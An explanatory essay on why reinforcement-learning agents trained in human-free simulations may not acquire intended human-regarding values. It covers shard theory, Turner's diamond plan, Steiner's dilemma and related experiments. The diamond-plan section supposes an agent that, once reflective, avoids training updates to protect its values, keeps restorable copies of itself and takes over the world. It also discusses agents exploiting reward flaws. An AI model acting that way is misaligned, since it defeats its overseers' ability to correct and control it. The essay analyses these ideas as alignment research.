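# What reinforcement learning agents learn in simple environments without humans, and why it may not match intended values

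## The claim, and the training plan it was made about

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and reward. A system acts, a scoring rule assigns the action a number, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Much of the research takes place in simple artificial worlds, most of which have no people in them. These worlds include mazes, board games, video games and simulated robot bodies, and researchers use them because a computer can easily run them millions of times.

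Charlie Steiner writes on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In January 2023 Steiner pointed out that an agent trained only in simple worlds can earn its reward with rules of thumb that take no account of people. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that the agent cares about people, even if its designers wanted it to. Steiner made this point as one half of a dilemma about a particular training plan.

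### Training by reward in a small case

Suppose a company wants a cart that moves crates around a warehouse, and starts by training it in simulation. The *environment* is a strip of three squares with a marked pad at the east end and a dead end at the west. The *agent* is the program that observes the strip and chooses the cart's moves. The cart starts each attempt in the middle square, carrying a crate, and can go east or west. Either move ends the attempt. The *reward* is the number the training process gives the agent after its action, which is 1 for reaching the pad and 0 for reaching the dead end. The *policy* is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Here, the policy can be described by a single number, p, the probability of going east.

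Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number that starts at 0, so that p starts at 0.5. A common family of methods, called policy gradient, changes θ after each attempt by this rule:

change in θ = α × R × (slope, with respect to θ, of the log-probability of the action taken)

R is the reward and α sets the size of the step. For a move east, the slope is 1 − p. With α = 1, the first delivery raises θ to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. The second raises p to about 0.71 and the third to 0.76, and after a hundred deliveries p is near 0.99. An attempt that ends in the dead end has R = 0, so it leaves θ unchanged.

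In a working system the policy is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers or more, but the rule has the same form. An update depends on the situation the agent was in, the action it took and the reward that followed. A situation that never comes up produces no updates, but updates from other situations can still change how the agent would behave in it, because one network handles them all.

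Designers usually train an agent on a *curriculum*, a sequence of environments and tasks that tends to go from simple to complex. The cart trains first on the strip, then in a room with shelves, then on a whole simulated warehouse floor. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. Any situation not in that range is *out of distribution*. If no simulated floor ever has a worker on it, and no reward depends on one, the cart has trained entirely in *human-free environments*. The company's *intended values* are the things it wants the agent to care about, which here are delivering crates and not hurting anyone. Those values also apply in situations that the simulation left out.

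### Turner's plan for an AI that makes diamonds

The plan Steiner had in mind comes from shard theory, an account of how values form in people and in trained agents. The theory's basic unit is the shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. Pope, Turner and colleagues began publishing *Shard Theory* in July 2022 as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the eighth post, describes, stage by stage, how quite ordinary techniques might produce an AI that cares about diamonds.

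Turner chose diamonds as a test case because they let him ask whether designers can give an agent a value of their choosing, without having to settle what future people want. In the story, it is therefore acceptable for the AI to kill everyone, as long as it then makes lots of diamonds. Turner cautions that he made up many of the details and expects a good part of them to be wrong. He also thought language modelling was a more likely route to general AI than reinforcement learning. In a note of 16 December 2022, he added that the plan does not aim for a diamond *maximiser*, an agent devoted to a single quantity, which he considers extremely hard to get.

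Training begins without reward. A very large network learns to predict several kinds of data without human labels. This teaches it concepts for the real world, including, Turner hopes, a concept of diamonds much like the human one. The network then learns to control a body by imitating recordings of humans acting in a simulation, and transfers that skill to real robots. The prediction data and the recordings both contain more diamonds than usual, and some recordings show people heading for diamonds because they want them. The plan therefore involves humans, since the network learns from their behaviour before it receives any reward.

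In the next stage, the agent receives reward for going near diamonds, and a policy-gradient rule adjusts the network after each batch of attempts. Turner expects the easiest adjustment to be a simple rule built on a concept that the network already has, roughly "IF diamond seen, THEN move towards it". But the agent might instead learn to pursue a *proxy*, a feature that coincided with reward in training but that the designers did not want it to pursue, such as gems, shiny things or objects in general. To prevent this, the designers replace the diamond with other things, such as a sapphire, a group of chairs or a white shiny object, and penalise the agent for approaching them. Few simple features other than "diamond" then separate the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. Turner adds that an agent this early in training knows nothing about the training process, so it cannot behave well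 merely to protect some other preference.

The agent then goes through a curriculum in which it first walks to a diamond, later wins simulated games of chess, and then solves increasingly hard real mazes. Each task ends with a diamond nearby and a reward. New shards form along the way, perhaps including one for solving mazes, but training strengthens the diamond shard most because diamonds are part of every rewarded event. In Turner's plan, the designers also offer the agent lotteries. It loses reward if it takes two certain diamonds and gains reward if it takes a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This pushes the agent towards wanting more diamonds, at least in choices it sees as similar.

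Other shards appear as by-products. The agent comes to seek power, which helps with many tasks, and it develops weak interests in reward itself and in human approval. According to Turner, the interest in approval stays weak because human approval was not the main cause of most of the rewards, so training seldom strengthened computations concerned with it. This explanation bears directly on Steiner's later claim.

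Eventually the agent becomes reflective, meaning it can model its own decisions and the process that trains it. If it still acts mostly to get diamonds, it can predict that a certain update would weaken that tendency and lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids the update. It sets up safeguards, such as a way to restore an earlier copy of itself if its values drift. It also takes over the world, and in the end its shards settle into one stable set of preferences that ranks diamonds highest.

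Turner lists ways this could fail. Shard theory may be wrong. The agent may not form a diamond concept or a diamond shard, or other shards may later displace the diamond shard. A sudden change in how the agent understands itself might also alter when its values become active. For example, an agent that thought it was a robot may discover that it runs on a server farm, and it is unclear what "being near" a diamond would then mean. Turner also grants that it would be harder to tell this story for human values than for diamonds, though he expects that someone could still do it.

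### Steiner's five steps and his dilemma

On 20 January 2023, Charlie Steiner took up that harder case in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, considering what it would take to use the same kind of reward on an agent that should want to do good things in general. A free parameter is a choice that a plan leaves open and on which its outcome depends. The original title called the missing steps "magic", by which Steiner meant steps that researchers must remind themselves they do not know how to do. A commenter who refers to the diamond post as his own, evidently Turner, replied that readers would take this to mean that shard theory needs the impossible, and suggested wording about free parameters. Steiner defended "magic" at first but then changed the title.

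He tells the story of such a plan in five steps:

1. The designers start with an unsupervised model of sensory data, that is, a network that has learned to represent the world without labels or reward.
2. On top of that model they train an agent by reward, with a carefully chosen curriculum and a reward signal that they believe matches "goodness in general" across it.
3. This training cultivates shards that want things in the vicinity of what is good by human values.
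4. The shards begin as mere bundles of heuristics (learned rules of thumb, each active in certain situations). In time they generalise far enough to become self-reflective, and the agent pursues goals while taking into account its own training and the possibility of modifying itself.
5. At that point the values lock in. From then on the agent's behaviour follows the concepts that its shards used to get good results in training, whatever would actually maximise the reward function.

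The plan Steiner describes clearly resembles the diamond plan but differs in two ways. First, it leaves out the stage in which the agent imitates people, and Steiner does not say whether people appear in the sensory data of the first step. Second, it has a different target. Designers can check fairly easily whether a robot is near a diamond, but they can at best hope that their reward matches "goodness in general" in the situations they thought to include.

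The plan needs lock-in, which Steiner describes in the comments as the process that keeps the agent from sliding into maximising the reward function as written. He compares this to a person who avoids heroin because they know how strongly it would stimulate the brain's own reward calculation. Such a person acts on values that earlier rewards helped to form, and declines the reward itself. But lock-in preserves whatever values the agent has when it happens. If the agent becomes reflective too early, Steiner writes, it will lock in simple goals that nobody wants, and if it does so too late, it will already have begun to exploit flaws in the reward function.

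The dilemma concerns the second step, the choice of curriculum and reward. If the curriculum consists only of simple environments, Steiner writes, the reinforcement learning agent "will learn heuristics that don't need to refer to humans". If the designers raise the complexity too fast, either training will fail outright or, more probably, the agent will learn heuristics that work better than doing nothing but aren't the intended ones. Steiner leaves open whether there is a "goldilocks zone" in between, where the agent learns more or less what its designers intended, and how the designers could become confident that it exists and that they have found it.

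Steiner considers the curriculum's content as open a question as its difficulty. Designers who want to teach concern for people have to decide whether the agent practises on individuals or groups, which ones, and for how long. They also have to decide how to reward its choices in ethical dilemmas, or whether to keep such dilemmas rare. Different decisions will produce different shards. Steiner thinks designers need a curriculum they have good reason to trust, but not necessarily the best one. He thinks the link between curricula and the concepts agents learn from them is ready for study. He suggests that researchers build curricula in moderately complex environments, such as Atari games and the physics simulator MuJoCo, and try to predict how the resulting agents will generalise.

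In the first half of the dilemma, Steiner writes that the heuristics "don't need to" refer to humans, which is much weaker than saying that they cannot. An agent in a simple world can collect all the available reward without any rule that mentions people, so the reward does not encourage it to learn one. Such a rule could still develop. If the data for the model of sensory data in step one came from places where people live, the model may already contain a concept of a person, and some heuristic could come to use it. To say that the heuristics cannot refer to humans, one would have to show that the agent has no such concept for a heuristic to use, and Steiner does not claim this.

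### The argument in four premises

Steiner devotes one sentence to simple environments and does not derive it. The argument below is a reconstruction based on his five steps and the shard-theory picture behind them, and he might well phrase parts of it differently.

1. Training by reward builds heuristics out of what occurred in training and earned reward.
2. In a human-free environment, nothing that occurs or earns reward involves humans.
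3. The intended values concern humans.
4. In richer situations, where there are people, the early heuristics still steer the agent.

Therefore the agent's behaviour there departs from the intended values.

The first premise is shard theory's own account of learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates it with a person who sees a friend smile. The person's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. This creates an influence on later decisions that is active in similar contexts. Without the friend, there would be no smile to reward. The second premise applies the same reasoning to an entire training environment. It is true by definition if the environment contains no humans,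 but it covers only the reward stage. A network that learned from human data beforehand, like that of the robot in the diamond plan, satisfies the premise during reward training even though it has already encountered people in its data.

The argument's third premise does not apply to Turner's original plan. Whether something is a diamond does not depend on people being present, so an agent could in principle learn to value diamonds in a world without people. The difficulty arises when designers keep the method but change the target from diamonds to human values, as in Steiner's version.

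The plan relies on the same mechanism as the objection's fourth premise. Turner needs the diamond shard, a value formed early in simple situations, to survive while the agent grows far more capable. An unwanted heuristic could survive in the same way, either because later training never gives the agent a reason to drop it or, as in Steiner's fifth step, because the agent has become reflective and protects the values it has. A defender of the plan who rejects the fourth premise altogether would have to explain why the good values persist when the bad ones do not.

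The strength of the conclusion depends on how we read Steiner's sentence. If heuristics from human-free training could not refer to humans, and the intended behaviour required that they did, the agent would certainly depart from that behaviour. Steiner's actual wording is that they need not refer to humans, which supports a weaker conclusion. Nothing in the reward trained the agent to match the intended values where people are concerned, so any match has another cause. Such matches can be common. The warehouse cart learned among shelves to steer around whatever blocks its way, and it will steer around a worker in the same way. But if a worker raises a hand to stop it, the training record gives the company no grounds for expecting it to stop, because that signal never affected the cart's reward.

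## Heuristics, values, and what it takes to refer to humans

Suppose the warehouse cart, now working in a real building, slows down whenever a worker comes near. It may have a rule about moving obstacles or a rule about people, or it may prefer outcomes in which nobody gets hurt. The company could not tell which by watching an ordinary shift. Steiner's argument is about heuristics (rules of thumb) that don't refer to humans, so testing it requires a definition of "heuristic" that excludes values and a definition of "refers to humans" that researchers can check in a trained network.

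### Heuristics and values

Shard theory draws no sharp line between heuristics and values, because its definition of a shard fits a rule of thumb as well as it fits a moral principle. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes the theory as a programme for explaining how patterns of reward relate to the values that people and machines acquire as they learn.

Turner illustrates the range with someone who eats pizza with friends. The first bite reinforces several thoughts, including roughly "if a slice is in front of me and I am hungry, raise it to my mouth" and the thought that it will be fun to see friends. The first connects a sight with a movement, while the second refers to a future evening and will lead to a phone call one week and a bus ride the next, depending on which makes the evening happen.

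That difference gives a workable definition. A heuristic attaches to actions: in a certain kind of situation, it makes a certain move more likely. A value attaches to outcomes, and favours whichever move the agent expects to bring the outcome about. As formulas for how strongly each one recommends an action:

heuristic: score(action) = h(what the agent observes, action)

value: score(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | what the agent observes, action) × v(outcome)

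Here h is a learned table or function, P is the agent's own estimate of where the action leads, and v is how much the agent favours each outcome. Only the value requires the agent to forecast outcomes. A heuristic takes less computation, and it works just as well as long as the world resembles the one where the agent learned it. An agent can have both, and a heuristic may determine which outcomes the agent forecasts.

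Pope described human values more fully in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. People rank the plans they are considering, as in the second formula, but their values also affect which plans occur to them. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of the fire brigade but not of an explosion, which would also get her out by throwing her body clear.

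The host, Daniel Filan, objected that habit and ease also shape which plans come to mind, and nobody would call those values. Pope answered that the parts of our planning we call values are mostly the ones that other people encourage and that we want to keep. A person wants to stay good, but would happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than at another. This answer doesn't help much with an agent that has never had a society to encourage it, but Pope's point about which plans come to mind still applies. An agent that learned to plan in empty simulations never lost reward for a plan that would injure someone, so its training did nothing to discourage such plans.

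### What reward strengthens

Turner argued in 2022 that, at least in policy-gradient training, reward shapes an agent's goals but is not necessarily what the agent pursues. He was disputing the common textbook description of reward as the quantity that an agent tries to maximise. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the success, and those mostly concerned trash, bins and gripping. The robot may later work out what the button does, but nothing in its history has made it pursue button presses. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward over doing the task when it could not have both.

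This is the most careful form of the argument's first premise. Some critics reply that once an agent understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more reward than doing the task whenever the two differ, so training will favour agents that aim at reward. Defenders of Turner's view answer that training can strengthen only what the agent tries. If doing the task earned reward early in training, the agent may already care about the task by the time it could get reward without doing it, and may then choose not to.

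Turner later gave up part of his case. He had assumed that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about it. In 2025 he acknowledged that language models already have the concept when reward training begins, because the text they were first trained on discusses it.

His correction applies to more than the concept of reward. An update most easily builds on what a network can already compute. In Turner's illustration, someone who already runs away from wolves needs only one fright from a bear to start running from large furry animals in general. What an agent learns from reward therefore depends on the concepts it already has as well as on what happens in training.

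Shard theory also uses people as evidence for its premise, but this evidence is weaker. According to the theory, people learn their values, starting from a few crude inborn rewards. Yet twin studies find that differences in people's political, religious and moral values are partly heritable. Genes might act by changing the inborn rewards, so this finding does not refute the theory, but it makes people a doubtful model for an agent whose values come from reward alone. A network that starts from random numbers inherits nothing, so evidence for the premise in such agents has to come from experiments with networks.

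### Would more varied training replace the heuristics?

Some alignment researchers expect heuristics to be temporary. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay replying to shard theory and related views, argues for this. A wrapper-mind is an agent that has one fixed goal and uses everything else it has learned to pursue that goal.

The essay's author accepts that in a narrow environment, an agent can do well on the rule that training rewards, R, without representing it. A calculator needs no goals to add correctly, and a shallow rule is faster than working out consequences. But if training moves the agent between many complex environments, some of them entirely new to it, whatever proxy its heuristics jointly lead it to pursue will diverge from R in at least one of them. The agent will then do badly there and be corrected. The author concludes that the corrections stop only when the agent represents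 R explicitly and acts on it.

The author then argues that such an agent would pursue nothing besides R. In episodes with few resources or a poor chance of success, effort spent on any other goal reduces reward, so updates gradually remove the other goals. The author accepts that training may stop before this point, as the author thinks it did in humans, and that shards are a real stage along the way.

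One commenter replied that the essay conflates how an agent makes decisions with what it aims at. An agent could be a wrapper-mind whose goal merely correlates with R. If it is clever enough to work out what training rewards, it can earn as much reward as an agent that wants R for its own sake, and training would not separate the two. An agent could also avoid correction by ceasing to explore or by breaking out of training. The commenter also suspected that the argument was circular. If "sufficiently diverse" just means "diverse enough to produce an agent that pursues R", the conclusion is true by definition and predicts nothing.

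The author responded with a version that avoids the phrase. If an environment is so varied that the heuristics needed to cover it would not fit in the agent's memory, the agent must invent heuristics as it goes, and training will favour machinery that invents ones that serve R. The commenter agreed that a capable agent needs such machinery, but saw no reason why it could not serve existing shards instead. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans use their general ability to plan for whatever they want. The author granted that the machinery would probably end up aimed at a proxy of R, and claimed only that training would keep pulling it closer to R.

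Neither side offered an experiment, but the dispute matters much less for human-free training than one might expect. Suppose the essay is entirely right, and the company trains its cart in a thousand different simulated warehouses until it represents R, the delivery of crates, exactly. By the second step of the essay's argument, the cart would pursue deliveries at the expense of everything else, including the workers in a real warehouse. Variety corrects an agent only about things that vary and affect its reward, so it can't correct how the cart treats people, who appear in none of the simulations.

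### The agent that turns towards gems

The difference between a heuristic and a value is easier to see in an agent with a single habit. Its designers trained it in small open rooms, each with a gem in plain view, and rewarded it for touching the gem. It now turns towards the gem every time and walks forward. It may value gems, or it may only have learned this movement.

Two different agents would turn towards the gem in every training room. One follows a rule that scores turning towards the gem as 2 and turning away as 0. The other puts a value of 1 on having the gem, and estimates its chance of getting it at 0.9 if it turns towards the gem and 0.3 if it turns away.

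Now the designers put a pane of glass in front of the gem and leave an open doorway behind the agent that leads around to it. The rule still gives 2 and 0, so the first agent walks into the glass and keeps pushing. The second agent's estimates change to perhaps 0.05 and 0.8, so it turns away from the gem and reaches it through the doorway. The two agents would also behave differently if a mirror showed the gem on the wrong side of the room, or if a lever delivered the gem from a closed box.

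Passing such a test is weak evidence if the agent has faced a similar one before. If the training rooms contained glass panes, the agent could pass by learning a second rule, such as "at glass, go back through the door." An agent that wants the gem might also fail because it doesn't understand glass, so the designers should first check that it can predict what the glass will do. Even an agent that passes might not want the gem specifically. It might work just as hard to reach a white pebble, or the reward that used to follow the gem. Finding out requires further tests that put the gem, the pebble and the reward in different places.

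Each new route that the agent finds without further reward is more evidence that it has a value rather than a list of separate rules. Researchers who can look inside the network can test this more directly by changing its internal signal for the goal and checking whether the agent's route changes with it, as one team did with a maze-solving network.

### Three grades of reference

Referring to humans also comes in grades, and they need separate tests.

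A network *represents* people if a simple classifier can reliably detect a person's presence or condition from some pattern in the network's internal activity. The network *predicts* with that representation if its forecasts depend on the pattern. The representation *carries weight* if changing it, with the rest of the situation held fixed, changes which action the agent prefers.

The cart can have each of these without the next. Suppose the company trains its camera network to compress and rebuild pictures taken in the real warehouse. Workers appear in many of the pictures, and the network learns to represent them. If the rest of the system reads only the distance to the nearest surface, it doesn't use the pattern for "worker".

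Then the company adds a component that forecasts the next picture. This component learns to use the pattern to predict when a worker pushing a trolley is about to come out of an aisle. The steering component was rewarded only in a simulation without workers, so it still takes the shortest route to the pad, regardless of the forecast.

Finally, suppose the forecast makes the cart wait for the worker to pass. To test whether the cart is responding to the worker as a worker, the company can roll a barrel out of the same aisle at the same speed. If the cart waits for the barrel too, it has a rule about moving objects. The cart that learned to swerve among shelves would also fail this test, even though it never hits anyone.

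A heuristic can refer to humans without the agent predicting anything. For example, a cart that stops when it sees a high-visibility vest is using a crude representation of people to choose its actions. A value that refers to humans also requires prediction, because the agent has to estimate how its actions will affect them.

An agent's choices can depend on people without the agent having any goodwill toward them, just as a burglar's choices depend closely on where the guard is. Together, the three grades show that people affect what an agent does, but not whether that effect is good for them.

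### A room that people have arranged

An environment without people in it can still reflect what people have done there. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually arranged the places where robots will work to suit themselves. In their main example, a woman called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. A robot whose reward covers only the door walks straight through the vase. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plainer account of the same work, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) stress that this robot foresees the breakage. It breaks the vase anyway because its reward gives the breakage no weight.

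Yet the vase was whole when the robot arrived, although Alice had been walking about the room for some time. Shah and colleagues turn this into a method for inferring what she wants. They describe each state of the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assume that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. They also assume that she acts roughly sensibly, so that the more an action serves her reward, the more probable it is. For any set of weights, the method then adds up the probability of every past that could have ended in the room as the robot finds it:

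p(room now | weights) = sum over all pasts that end in this room of p(past | weights)

It chooses the weights that make this number largest, and adds the resulting reward to the one that Alice stated.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time with a choice of two equally short routes, one of which runs through the vase. If she did not care about the vase, it would have survived all five crossings with probability (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. If she cared, it would almost certainly have survived. Finding it whole therefore favours the idea that she cares by a factor of about 32. But if the vase stood in a corner she never had reason to visit, it would be whole in either case, and the factor would be 1.

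The method's results in small grid worlds follow this pattern. Shah and colleagues compared it with a policy that followed only the stated reward and with two that also penalised side effects, one for changing features of the room and one for making states unreachable. Only their method went to pick apples after finding two in a basket, with no stated reward, and kept a toy train supplied with batteries when the stated reward mentioned only the door. The battery result was partly a mistake, because the method inferred that Alice disliked batteries, which in that world is nearly indistinguishable from wanting the train to run. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken and the method was given her starting position, it broke the vase, while both side-effect policies left it intact.

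Alice's room counts as a human-free environment under the definition, because no person appears in it and whether the robot reaches the door does not depend on one. The room still contains good evidence about a person's preferences. The robot that follows its stated reward ignores this evidence, while the other robot spares the vase because its designers supplied the idea that someone like Alice had been there, a model of how the room works, and a list of features that might matter to her. Shah and colleagues call the known model and the hand-written features unrealistic, but say their method needs them because it would otherwise be hard to infer from a single state what a person had caused.

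*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the assumption about a person explicit by treating the state of a room as a choice that a human made from all the states it could have been in. A robot can then infer from an untrodden carpet that it should keep off, because people could have walked on the carpet and did not. An equally clean carpet that a level generator has just drawn is not evidence about anyone, because nobody has had the chance to walk on it.

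Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of the hand-written parts by having the system learn features and how to reason backwards from a state. It reproduced a skill in the MuJoCo physics simulator after seeing one state, taken from a policy that already performed the skill optimally. The system still had to assume that an agent had been acting with a purpose, although here the agent was that policy and not a human.

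Under the definition above, it is the agent that refers to humans, and the environment can only provide evidence of them. For example, a learner could infer from an arranged room that a person arranged it, but an ordinary agent trained to get a reward at the door doesn't need to make that inference.

### Tests with a simulated human

Few researchers have looked directly for human preferences inside agents not trained to represent them. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, built a grid world in which an agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. Once the agent has taken too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking apples away, which reduces the agent's reward. A second button switches on an electric fence, which scares the human off if it tries to take an apple. The fence also lowers the reward for every step it is on, so the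 best strategy is to switch it on just before the human becomes angry. The agent sees the world as an image in which horizontal stripes represent the human and vertical stripes represent the apples.

Wichers trained agents with DQN, in which a network estimates the future reward, or Q-value, of each possible action. Wichers then trained a separate classifier to predict from the activity in the agent's last hidden layer whether the human was content, or was angry or frightened off. The classifier was trained on only 50 labelled examples and tested on 500 others. Other classifiers received different inputs, such as the raw image. In a control condition, the human still took apples, but the agent lost nothing as a result.

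Each score is an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random state with a content human above a random state with a discontented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier received | Human costs the agent reward | Human costs it nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's hidden activity | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Best single unit of that activity | 0.88 | 0.73 |
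| Raw image | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Agent's Q-values | 0.79 | not tested |
| Compressed image from an autoencoder | 0.60 | not tested |

The right-hand column matters most for Steiner's argument. There, the agent could see the human throughout training, but its reward did not depend on what the human felt. Its hidden activity was about as informative as the raw image, whereas in an agent that stood to lose apples, one hidden unit carried most of the information. Seeing the human was therefore not enough to make the network organise the information this well. The classifier also did much better with the hidden activity than with the Q-values, so the network contained more information about the human than its reward estimates showed.

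It is less certain what the network represents. In this environment, the number of apples the agent has taken determines whether humans get angry, so the classifier may be detecting an apple count close to a threshold rather than anger itself. Distinguishing the two would require humans who get angry at different apple counts.

If the network does represent the human's mood, the agent very probably uses that representation to choose its actions, since timing the fence well depends on it, though Wichers did not alter the representation to check. In that case, the agent uses information about the human to drive the human away and keep the apples. Wichers recognizes that an agent can understand preferences without serving them, and proposes to extract the representation, use it as a new reward and train the agent further, repeating this as the agent's understanding improves. The 2020 experiments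 did not include that step.

In *Extraction of human preferences*, Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021) took the idea further at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, but had less success. They again used 50 examples for training and 500 for validation. In a grid world with apples and a fence, a classifier built on layers of the trained agent reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for one that learned from the images alone. The gain of 0.02 was smaller than the 0.13 in the earlier work, mostly because the image classifier did better than before.

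The team then tried VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom. A monster stood in for the human, and its "preference" was whether it was attacking the agent or an infected marine. Both classifiers scored 0.82, and a third approach, which searched for a useful part of the agent's network, scored 0.75. The team saw no advantage in using the agent's knowledge and ended the project.

A reader suggested that the method helps only with preferences between two extremes. If a preference is obvious from the image, the agent's network adds nothing, and if it is too subtle, the agent will not have learned it either. One of the team agreed that the grid world was probably too easy, and said they had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition. The negative result in Doom therefore does not show that the agent failed to represent the monster's target, because a network can represent something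 well and still add nothing to what a classifier can get from the image.

Both studies put a simulated human in the environment. Wichers also asserts that an agent "won't learn human preferences" without at least simulated humans around it. This is close to a claim Steiner's argument depends on, but neither study trained an agent in an environment without a simulated human.

### The first two premises

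Jacob Hilton and colleagues give a general reason to expect what Wichers asserts. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), they studied agents trained on different numbers of levels of CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. Agents trained on more levels performed better on new ones, and humans could interpret more of the features in their networks. Hilton and colleagues proposed a *diversity hypothesis* that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough at that level. An environment without humans has no diversity of people, so the hypothesis predicts that agents trained there will not form a clear feature for a person, however much the walls and crates vary.

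This hypothesis comes from one game and concerns only features that observers can interpret. An agent might still have a hard-to-interpret pattern that responds to people as well as to forklifts and swinging doors. The prediction also doesn't cover a network that was pretrained on human data and keeps the features it learned.

The first premise, that reward builds heuristics out of what occurred and earned reward, fits Wichers's control condition well. The agent saw the human in both versions of the game, but the human's mood was easy to read from its network only in the version where the mood affected its reward. This is one small experiment, and its training method is outside the policy-gradient family that Turner had in mind. The premise also leaves out the concepts an agent had before reward training, which its heuristics can draw on. With those concepts included, the premise is a reasonable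 description of how training by reward tends to work. The dispute over wrapper-minds does not weaken its use here, since an agent that replaced its heuristics with the training goal would have a goal without people in it.

The second premise is that nothing that occurs or earns reward in a human-free environment involves humans. This is true by definition for reward, but it is too strong for what occurs, because people may have arranged the environment. A safer claim is that nothing in such an environment gives an agent trained by reward a reason to use any information about people that the environment contains. If the company copies its simulation from a real warehouse, the aisles will be wide enough for two workers to pass each other. The cart will learn to take corners faster in these aisles, and it can do so without knowing why they are so wide.

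## Why training without humans leaves the intended values open

Suppose a company writes a reward function that scores every situation exactly as it wants, including situations with people in them. If it then trains its robot where there are no people, the part of the function about people has no effect on the result. The company would have got the same robot if the function had left people out or rewarded injuring them. Steiner's argument relies on this fact, which has a short proof.

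### Two reward functions and one training run

A training run consists of many attempts, each in some *level*, meaning one particular layout of the environment. The agent starts in a state s₀, takes an action a₀, arrives in state s₁, and so on. A reward function R assigns a number to each of these transitions. The *return* of the attempt is their sum, in which later rewards usually count for less:

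return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The sum includes only transitions that happened. So if two reward functions, R and R′, give the same number for every transition that occurs in training, they give the same return for every training attempt, however much they differ on other transitions.

The updates are then the same too. If we train two copies of one network with the same sequence of random draws, one on R and the other on R′, both choose the same actions in the first batch of attempts, so they pass through the same states and earn the same returns. A policy-gradient update depends only on those states, actions and returns, so both copies undergo the same update and start the second batch identical. The same holds for every later batch, so the two networks finish with identical weights. They will behave identically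 everywhere, including in states where R and R′ disagree completely.

The proof holds for any method that uses the reward function only to score what the agent has done. Designers who train twenty networks and keep the highest-scoring one will choose the same network under R and R′. Testing on new levels from the same generator does not help, because R and R′ agree on those levels too.

Two reward functions can also give the same returns by accident in an environment that contains people. If the robot never collides with anyone during training, a penalty for collisions with people doesn't affect its returns. More exploration would eventually reveal the difference, but not in an environment without people, because no action there can lead to a transition that includes a person.

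### The route through a person

For example, a wheeled robot might be trained to fetch gems with a reward that subtracts 0.1 for each move and adds 1 for reaching the gem, with no discounting. The intended reward is the same, except that it also subtracts 10 if the robot drives through a person. In a level without people, any route of n moves to the gem scores 1 − 0.1n under both rewards, so the designers could not tell from any record of the robot's scores which one they had used.

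Then the robot goes to work in a building where someone is standing on the shortest route.

| Route | Training reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 moves, through the person | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 10 = −9.4 |
| 8 moves, around the person | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

The training reward is 0.4 higher for the short route than for the detour, while the intended reward is 9.6 higher for the detour. A third function, which *adds* 10 for driving through a person, would give the short route 10.6 and would still have produced the same robot. Nobody would write such a function, but it fits the training record exactly as well as the intended one does.

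None of this determines what the robot will do when its camera shows a person. Its network must still produce some output, and that output depends on what it learned about other things. The robot may take the detour for reasons unrelated to the penalty, just as the warehouse cart steers around workers because it learned to steer around shelves.

A toy model shows where the answer comes from. Let the robot rank routes with three adjustable numbers:

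score = a × gems collected + b × moves + c × people driven through

Suppose training fits these numbers to the returns and brings a to 1 and b to −0.1. Every adjustment to c is proportional to the number of people driven through, which is always 0 in training, so c stays where it started. The robot takes the short route whenever 0.6 + c is more than 0.2, so whenever c is above −0.4. If the designers drew the starting value at random around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that it falls below −0.4 is about 3 in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 34%. Many training set-ups also include weight decay, which shrinks each adjustable number towards zero unless the training data counteract it. Nothing in the data counteracts it for c, so c shrinks to zero and people on a route no longer affect the robot's choice.

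Real networks rarely have one separate number for people. Their response to a person depends on features that also respond to pillars and boxes, and a network that has already learned from human data starts with richer features. The model still shows that when the reward doesn't affect the response to people, that response depends on the network's starting point, its architecture, and what it learned about things that resemble people.

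*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard formal treatment of this gap between what training scores and what designers want. Each of its test environments has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden *performance function*, which scores what the designers actually want. The paper calls a task a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. The gem robot is hard to classify this way, because the same robot has a specification problem if its designers forgot the penalty for people and a robustness problem if they remembered it.

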